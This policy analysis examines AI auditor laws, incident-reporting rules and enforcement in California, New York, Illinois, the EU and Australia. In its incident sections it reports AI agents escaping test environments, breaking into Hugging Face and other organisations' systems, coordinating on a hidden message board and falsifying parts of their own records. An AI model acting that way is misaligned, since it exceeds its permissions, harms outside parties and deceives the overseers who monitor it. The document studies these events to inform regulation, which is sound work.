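In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, SB 813 establishes standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

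The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the scheme as it stood in July, before the final amendments. The state would set up a seven-member commission by July 2027. The governor would appoint five members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, someone from civil society and someone representing workers. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or their delegates, would fill the other seats. The commission would write a minimum standard for checking whether a system complies with California law and an advanced standard for checking whether it goes substantially further. It would review both at least once a year. An IVO is an auditor that the state designates as capable of assessing systems against the advanced standard.

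Unlike the Illinois act, this scheme provides a way to discipline auditors. The commission would write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor from the register for reasons such as misrepresentations in reports, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. Either penalty could hurt a firm whose business depends on its registration.

Companies' reasons to volunteer are much weaker. Failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable. A 2025 version of the bill offered certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. That would have been a strong incentive, but a lenient certifier could have deprived injured people of compensation. Without that defense, a developer that expects a bad assessment can choose not to request one. Virginia lawmakers also considered IVOs, in HB 797.

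Under the White House accord, six companies promise to be audited, but each chooses its own auditor, negotiates the fee and has the findings sent to its own board. Companies also chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system, but there the regulator received the audit reports.

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the company long term instead of visiting once a year. They could follow a model from early training and might see staff using a new version internally months before its release, which a yearly audit would easily miss.

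Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, proposes that embedded evaluators test specific safety claims and report publicly on the results. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model trying to sabotage the company's research. The evaluator could stage sabotage attempts and count how many the monitoring missed. Apollo welcomed the companies' promise but warned that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access, too few resources, or no influence on decisions.

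More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, and for each company to host several evaluator organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Hosting several would make it harder for a company to get a favorable report by picking a sympathetic one.

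The second condition, on other business, goes further than the Illinois act but would still leave evaluators somewhat dependent on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI gave METR free use of about $400,000 worth of its models. This was neither a fee nor a reward for a particular finding, but an evaluator that needs expensive models for its work has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them.

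Anthropic has published a proposal for a law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and be able to ask questions. It would publish a review covering the report's rigor, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review. These terms are much better for the evaluator than those METR had at OpenAI, but the developer would still pick the evaluator.

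### The ASSURE Act

California may soon take that choice away from developers. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make SB 53 much stronger. Her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says large frontier developers would have "state-assigned embedded evaluators".

The rest of the bill is just as ambitious:

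- **Coverage.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the computing threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25. A large developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of one with $500 million in revenue.
- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release. The risks would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement.
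- **Incident reports.** The bill would extend reporting to the kind of loss-of-control incidents that happened in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- **Emergency orders.** The California Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Its powers would include suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).
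- **Institutions and staff.** The bill would strengthen protection for whistleblowers. Mowshowitz's outline of it also lists sections on penalties and on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

The new coverage rules would apply to well-funded startups with little revenue and to some of the very capable models that fall below SB 53's computing threshold. Assessment before internal use would cover unreleased models, like some of those in the Hugging Face attack.

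If the state assigns evaluators, developers can't choose lenient ones. This addresses the main weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed, and it would work best if developers also had no say in the fee. Evaluators who spend a year in the same office as the engineers they assess may still come to see things the engineers' way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants may stay at one site. Developers could also reasonably worry about letting people they didn't choose work near their model weights.

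The bill's sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz notes that it follows recommendations from a report that Newsom's administration commissioned. Lawmakers may still change the bill a great deal. Newsweek mentions a draft federal bill that would displace state laws on AI model development for three years.

Under SB 27, another California bill from the same day, developers would report every month how they divided their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An independent auditor would verify the figures. This work is closer to ordinary accounting than to judging a biology trial, because computing use leaves records from which two auditors should get the same total.

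Massachusetts could require outside model evaluations even sooner. In July 2026, its Senate passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, while Illinois requires only compliance audits. The provision is in the Senate's version of an economic development bill but not the House's, and the two chambers must agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

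| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the framework and related duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company that wants an assessment | Compliance with state law, or performance beyond it |
| White House accord | No, but six companies promised one | The developer | Whether internal controls work |
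| ASSURE Act (a bill) | Yes, for large developers | The state | The developer's work, from inside the company |

### When companies decide whether the law applies

An audit law can also fail because few companies get audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

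The central calculation is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using the tool however low the ratio, as long as it publishes the figure. The employer may still face a discrimination suit under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

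The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". An employer that disliked its audit result could also withhold it without outsiders knowing.

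New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review published by the Office of the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the city department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and received only two. When the department reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Operators on the city's information line also sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law to the wrong place.

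Illinois should do better on this point because large frontier developers are few and well known. From January 2027, each must file a yearly disclosure statement before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials will have a list of the companies that must be audited. The definition of a large frontier developer also depends on numbers, which leave less room for argument than the phrase "substantially assist".

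However, one of those numbers is the amount of computation used in training, which usually only the developer knows. Some leading models now use fewer than 10^26 operations, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a developer that stays off the list is really below that level. A law could reduce this problem by requiring any company above the revenue threshold that trains general-purpose models to declare how much computation it used. The law could then penalize false declarations.

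### Too few auditors

All of these plans draw on the same small group of people, and governments are hiring from it too. The six signers of the accord need auditors by the end of 2026, Illinois's audits start in 2028, and California and Massachusetts may add work.

Auditing AI developers would take a modest number of people. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for four months a year, the work would occupy about 27 people full time. The unit that evaluates models in the EU's AI Office had 36 people in August 2026, so one country could train that many if it wanted to. But permanently embedding five evaluators in each of the ten companies would take 50 people, and most of those who understand frontier models well enough have ties to the companies that build them.

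Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. A former OpenAI researcher may be the best person to find what OpenAI has missed, but may still own its shares. A young evaluator may hesitate to offend a developer because they hope to work there for several times the pay. A law could make auditors wait a year or two before joining a company they have audited, but this would deter some good people from becoming auditors.

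If Illinois sets weak competence rules and accepts any accounting firm that hires a consultant with some knowledge of AI safety, there will be plenty of auditors by 2028, but some will check little more than whether the right documents exist. The better compromise is probably to require financial independence from the start and let firms combine their skills, with accountants examining records and specialists examining tests. Anthropic's proposal also asks governments to help the field grow. Pooling fees from all the developers would reduce conflicts of interest and also help the field grow, because auditors could hire and train people without knowing which client would pay them next year.

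### The danger of a clean report

Gujarat's old audit system missed much of the pollution, and residents who trusted its reports would have been worse informed than those who had never seen them. Even if every plant in the 7% reported as over the particulate limit was over it, more than half of the plants reported as within the limit were over it too.

An honest AI audit can also mislead, because a developer can comply fully with a framework that promises only a weak test, such as the written quiz on biology. Many readers will miss this, and some professional descriptions obscure it. Cooley, for example, lists increased "confidence in model safety" among the benefits of external verification, although Illinois doesn't require auditors to test the model.

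Developers also have legal reasons to keep audits narrow. The law firm Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. This is normal legal advice, but a developer that follows it might have lawyers supervise its most revealing internal reviews and argue that the auditor can't see them.

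Illinois requires the report to describe its methods and evidence, which should help careful readers. But most people will read only the summary, which the developer writes. It would be better if the auditor wrote the summary too, and stated near the top what the audit did not cover, such as whether the biology test was any good. California's SB 813 contains a related precaution, a prominent notice that publishing a standard does not mean the state endorses any AI system.

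### Government evaluators and political pressure

If private auditors depend too much on the companies that pay them, the government could do the audits itself. Federal officials already test models at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. CAISSI doesn't rely on contracts with developers to pay its staff, but it has had trouble staying independent of politicians.

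In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

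Some critics fear that officials could change or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

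CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This makes interference with the findings much harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the administration says about a model, though it doesn't prove that anyone has interfered. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

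Evaluators assigned by California would face some of the same pressure, since a governor who wants to keep AI companies in the state might prefer mild findings. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that evaluators publish on a set schedule without asking permission. Using both government and private evaluators would also help. A developer can threaten to drop a private firm and a president can reorganize an agency, but pressuring both at once is harder.

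## Incident reporting

Incidents can happen at any time, including between scheduled audits. A reporting duty requires developers to tell the government soon after an incident, so that officials can respond and other developers can avoid the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had entered outside organizations' systems without permission. California had the only state reporting law in force at the time, and it apparently covered none of these incidents.

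### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in nearly the same words. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
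2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A developer must report deception of this kind even if it hurts nobody, but must report other incidents only after someone has suffered harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would require the developer to report the theft only if it led to an injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's act contain the same list.

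The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets fixed reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

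| | California | New York and Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | The four kinds listed above | The same four | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief in it | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
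| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Updates every four weeks and a final report |

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline applies even when a company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

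The definition of a reportable incident will probably matter much more than the deadline for reporting it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law, but a shorter deadline only gives officials earlier news of the same few events.

### When the clock starts

Suppose monitoring software at the biology chatbot's developer flags something odd on a Monday. On Thursday, an engineer finds good evidence that the model has been deceiving the company's monitors, seriously enough to count as a reportable incident. Investigators confirm it three weeks later.

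In New York and Illinois, the developer would have to report by Sunday. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If discovering an incident means confirming it, a slow investigation would extend the deadline, and the report could arrive 36 days after the engineer's finding.

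All of these reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that barely monitors its models may never have to report anything. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The European Commission also wants companies to keep records before any incident occurs, because early evidence is "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

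The three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it may not cover some dangerous situations. For example, the chatbot's developer might find that a user has obtained a workable plan for a biological weapon and is buying equipment. This doesn't seem to be a critical safety incident, because nobody has suffered harm yet, the developer hasn't lost control of the chatbot, and the chatbot hasn't deceived its developer. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the reporting laws don't clearly require it to.

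### What officials do with a report

California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York developers will report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers will report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Members of the public can also file reports, and Cal OES accepts them through the same portal developers use.

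The states ask for very little information. A report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so a developer that reports a loss of control on the third day and finds the cause in the sixth week need not tell the state the cause.

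Signatories of the European Code have to explain much more. According to the Future of Life Institute, their reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. This is considerably more work, but officials who don't know the cause can't judge whether another developer's models have the same problem.

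State officials must review the reports they receive from developers and may pass them to other parts of government. The reporting provisions don't require officials to investigate, warn other developers or tell the victim, and give them no power to order a fix. Developers' reports are exempt from public records laws. The public will see only anonymized, aggregated information in yearly reports, which begin in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

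Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But with so few frontier developers, officials will struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved, so they may publish very little. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law is working, because an outsider who hears of no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents, developers failed to report them, or the state is keeping the reports confidential. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

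### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test of these definitions is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED gives OpenAI's account of how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking. It kept the models in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for downloading software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

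The models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Around 1,200 agents had found an unauthorized message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI realized that its own test was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part within about a week.

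At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the facts with each part of the definition.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights that results in injury | No known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Almost certainly not |
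| Loss of control that causes injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | Agents communicated secretly and falsified parts of their own records | Arguably |

The attack involved two of the three model behaviors listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of enormous harm, and the reporting duty applies only if such a risk materializes. A court would probably reject the argument that a smaller harm is enough once a model has behaved in one of these ways, because that reading would make the word "catastrophic" nearly meaningless.

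Whether the deception provision applies is much less clear. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nothing in the public account suggests that it was trying to get the agents to falsify their records.

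Three other conditions are harder to settle. The agents must have deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, but METR found that they falsified only small parts of their records. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such a risk is easy to see in hundreds of agents attacking a real company, but less so in the false records. Finally, training the model must have taken more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI hasn't published the number used for the unreleased model behind most of the agents.

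Cal OES may well have been right, but it gave its answer before METR published its finding about the falsified records. Snow testified on August 10, and the finding came out later that month. If a state office relies on a company's public statements to decide whether the company should have reported an incident, it can easily miss the decisive fact. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

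The result would have been the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. A developer would have had to report the attack only if it met that definition, and then within 72 hours.

### Was it reportable in Europe?

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required this report but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

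It is unclear whether the attack meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. The break-in might count as serious harm to property. If the agents took personal data, it might also have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. In July it was still unclear whether they had taken data about Hugging Face's customers or partners. The Code of Practice covers the attack much more clearly, because a cyberattack on another company is plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

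Whether future incidents are reported may depend on which model is responsible, because the Act's duties cover only models on the EU market. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since become a commercial product, also took part. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act didn't apply. A reporting duty that starts at release doesn't cover the months of internal use beforehand, when accidents are especially likely.

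### Incidents that came out late or by choice

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

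Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases. Because they involved no deception or injury, they fall outside the state definition more clearly than the Hugging Face attack does. Under this definition, a model that hides a minor action from its developer could be more reportable than one that openly breaks into several companies. Deception deserves special attention because it makes every other safeguard less reliable, but that doesn't justify leaving out the break-ins.

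OpenAI's agents had also caused incidents before July. In early September, Reuters linked them to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. If OpenAI had been required to report such incidents, and had noticed them in time, officials could have asked about its test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

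Voluntary disclosure worked faster in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI had less to gain from silence because the victim had already announced the breach. A company that discovers an intrusion nobody else has noticed is much more tempted to say nothing.

### OpenAI's request and Australia's plan

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

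The word "could" is an improvement because it would cover some failed attempts. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. But the wording leaves out models that deceive or sabotage their own developer without affecting anyone else. It might also miss the German website if the agents took no confidential information there. A day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The wording would probably exclude that event too, even though a harmless escape still shows that the model can escape.

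*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one executive's suspicion that the request would also hold back competitors that can't afford the same safeguards. That may be part of the motive, but it is a weak argument against reporting, which costs far less than the monitoring and security measures OpenAI also asked for. California's ASSURE Act would also widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadlines.

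Australia reacted more strongly to a less damaging event. After the intrusion into the Medicare portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called for global safeguards on AI (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* confirms that the incident affected Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments. The review describes OpenAI as constructive after its first disclosure, but finds the timing and method of that disclosure inadequate.

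The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behavior can be harmless, so this duty could be much broader than the American ones. The reviewers considered the incident important more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

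The reviewers also criticized the government, whose procedures worked well against malicious hackers but were not designed for an AI agent that entered a government system while working on an unrelated task. Officials weren't sure how novel the event was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. A reporting law would not have solved this problem, because the people who receive a report also have to recognize what it means.

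The Australian government announced on November 10, 2026, that it would create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Mills (2026) adds in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in early 2027. Developers of the most advanced models would have six duties, including rapidly notifying the government of significant incidents. There is no bill yet, so it is unclear how Australia will define "significant" or "rapidly".

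### Reporting harm or reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The American laws mostly don't require developers to report near misses. This keeps the number of reports small and spares developers from reporting every strange thing a model does in a test, but it also means officials learn about a danger only after it has hurt someone.

Suppose that each time a model escapes its test environment, there is a 1% chance that it injures somebody. The chance that fifty escapes injure nobody is then about 60%. A state that requires reports only of injuries would probably not learn of these escapes, and might conclude that escapes don't happen. With near-miss reporting, it could see the pattern after the first few and ask developers what they were doing about it. Near-miss reporting matters more for AI than for most products because the next model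 may be much more capable than the one that escaped harmlessly.

A law that requires developers to report too many kinds of incident could produce more reports than officials can read. Suppose ten developers each file 500 reports a year, and ten of these 5,000 reports point to a serious danger. If each report takes two hours to read, two officials who each work 1,800 hours a year could read only 1,800 reports, or 36%. If they read the reports in no particular order, they would expect to find three or four of the ten.

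Heavy penalties for failing to report incidents can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyzes laws that require banks to report suspicious transactions. If a bank is fined for missing a suspicious transaction but not for reporting an innocent one, heavier fines lead it to report more transactions. At some point investigators learn less from the reports, because the bank no longer separates suspicious transactions from innocent ones.

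American rules on medical devices offer a workable middle course. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. An AI law could borrow this test and add a short list of examples, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, escaping its test environment, or interfering with its developer's monitoring. Without the list, developers would have a lot of discretion over what counts as "likely to cause serious harm if it happened again". Developers could report the listed events within 72 hours and less serious ones in a monthly summary, so that officials would know which to read first.

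### Aviation's two systems

American aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also send confidential reports of smaller mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs.

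A crash in December 1974 led to the voluntary reporting system in US aviation. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to collect reports from pilots in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA took over the following year. NASA removes the names before analyzing the reports, and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

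Pilots who report also get limited immunity, which makes reporting attractive. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot reported within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and not criminal, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years.

People have sent the system more than two million reports, which is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity can overcome the fear of punishment. The evidence that the reports made flying safer is weaker, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Researchers also can't tell from the reports how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to file one.

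AI developers have less protection when they report. The European Commission says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that this may not hold in practice. The American state laws keep reports from the public but give the developer no immunity for what it reports. In Illinois, the report will go directly to the attorney general, whose office sues companies on the state's behalf. A developer that isn't sure whether it must report an event would therefore have good reason to ask its lawyers to conclude that it need not.

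### Silence under compulsory rules

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that people will. A 1986 study by what is now the US Government Accountability Office found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers already had to report problems they learned about, but hospitals didn't. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

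Medical device manufacturers still often report adverse events late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report, and they met this deadline for 71% of the reports. Almost 14% arrived late, including 9% that arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The other reports had missing or invalid dates. The study included only reports that the FDA received, so it does not estimate how many were never sent. The FDA also receives more than a million reports a year, so a regulator can easily be flooded with reports and still receive many of them late.

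A study of US hospitals measured how many incidents go unreported. Medicare, the American insurance program for older people, requires hospitals to track harm to patients, and hospitals rely on internal incident reports to do it. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review patients' records for signs of harm, then checked whether the hospitals' systems contained a report of each event. The systems contained reports for only 14% of the events. Staff hadn't recognized most of the others as events they were supposed to report.

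These were reports within hospitals, so the figure doesn't show how often a company would break a law that requires it to notify the government. A large AI developer also has lawyers who know the law and far fewer events to consider than a hospital. But an engineer who sees an agent behave oddly has to recognize it as an incident before any lawyer hears about it. A definition based on "materially increased catastrophic risk" won't help that engineer much. A list of reportable events would help more, and so would logs that an outsider can check against the reports, as the inspector general's doctors did with patients' records.

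Limited immunity would be harder to design for AI than for aviation. A pilot, who risks losing a license, can remain anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report about a frontier model would often identify its developer. A company could also report a serious failure mainly to escape a penalty. The FAA deals with a similar problem in a separate program that lets airlines and other companies avoid a fine if they promptly disclose an unintentional violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. A state could offer AI developers the same terms for near misses while keeping full penalties for concealment and for incidents that hurt people.

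Individual employees at AI developers are more like pilots. They may see a near miss that their managers would rather not report, and they could lose their careers for reporting it. Cal OES already accepts reports from anyone, but only about critical safety incidents. A confidential channel for near misses, run by an agency that can't penalize anybody, would let engineers describe a problem without first deciding whether it meets the legal definition.

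## Enforcement

Enforcing a duty in these laws, such as the duty to report incidents, requires a clear test of whether a developer has broken it, a way to detect and prove the breach, and a body with the authority to act. The penalty must also be large enough to deter developers from breaking the duty.

### Which breach is easiest to prove

Suppose the developer of the biology chatbot skipped the trial it had promised in its framework, never hired an auditor, and did not report a critical safety incident. From 2028, all of this would be illegal in Illinois, and the state's attorney general could sue over it.

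| Breach | Is the test clear? | How might officials find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the promised trial | Only if the framework promised a definite trial | An auditor, a leak, or a demand for the company's records |
| Hired no auditor | Yes | No audit report arrives, so they ask for the auditor's contract |
| Did not report the incident | The deadline is clear, but the definition of an incident isn't | A victim, a leak or the press |

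The missing audit is the easiest to prove, because an official can check whether the developer has a contract with an auditor without knowing anything about AI. A missing incident report is also easy to prove once everyone agrees that a reportable incident took place, but the Hugging Face attack showed that this can be uncertain. For the skipped trial, the state would have to establish what the framework required on the day of release, what the developer did instead, and whether the wording allowed it. The wording can be disputed, as when OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what one table meant.

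Failing to hire an auditor is the easiest breach to prove, but failing to run a chatbot trial matters most, because the trial might reveal that the chatbot is dangerous. Hiring an auditor protects nobody directly. The audit duty is useful for enforcement mainly because a good auditor would notice that the trial never happened.

### The fines, and who can impose them

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failure to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for those that don't.

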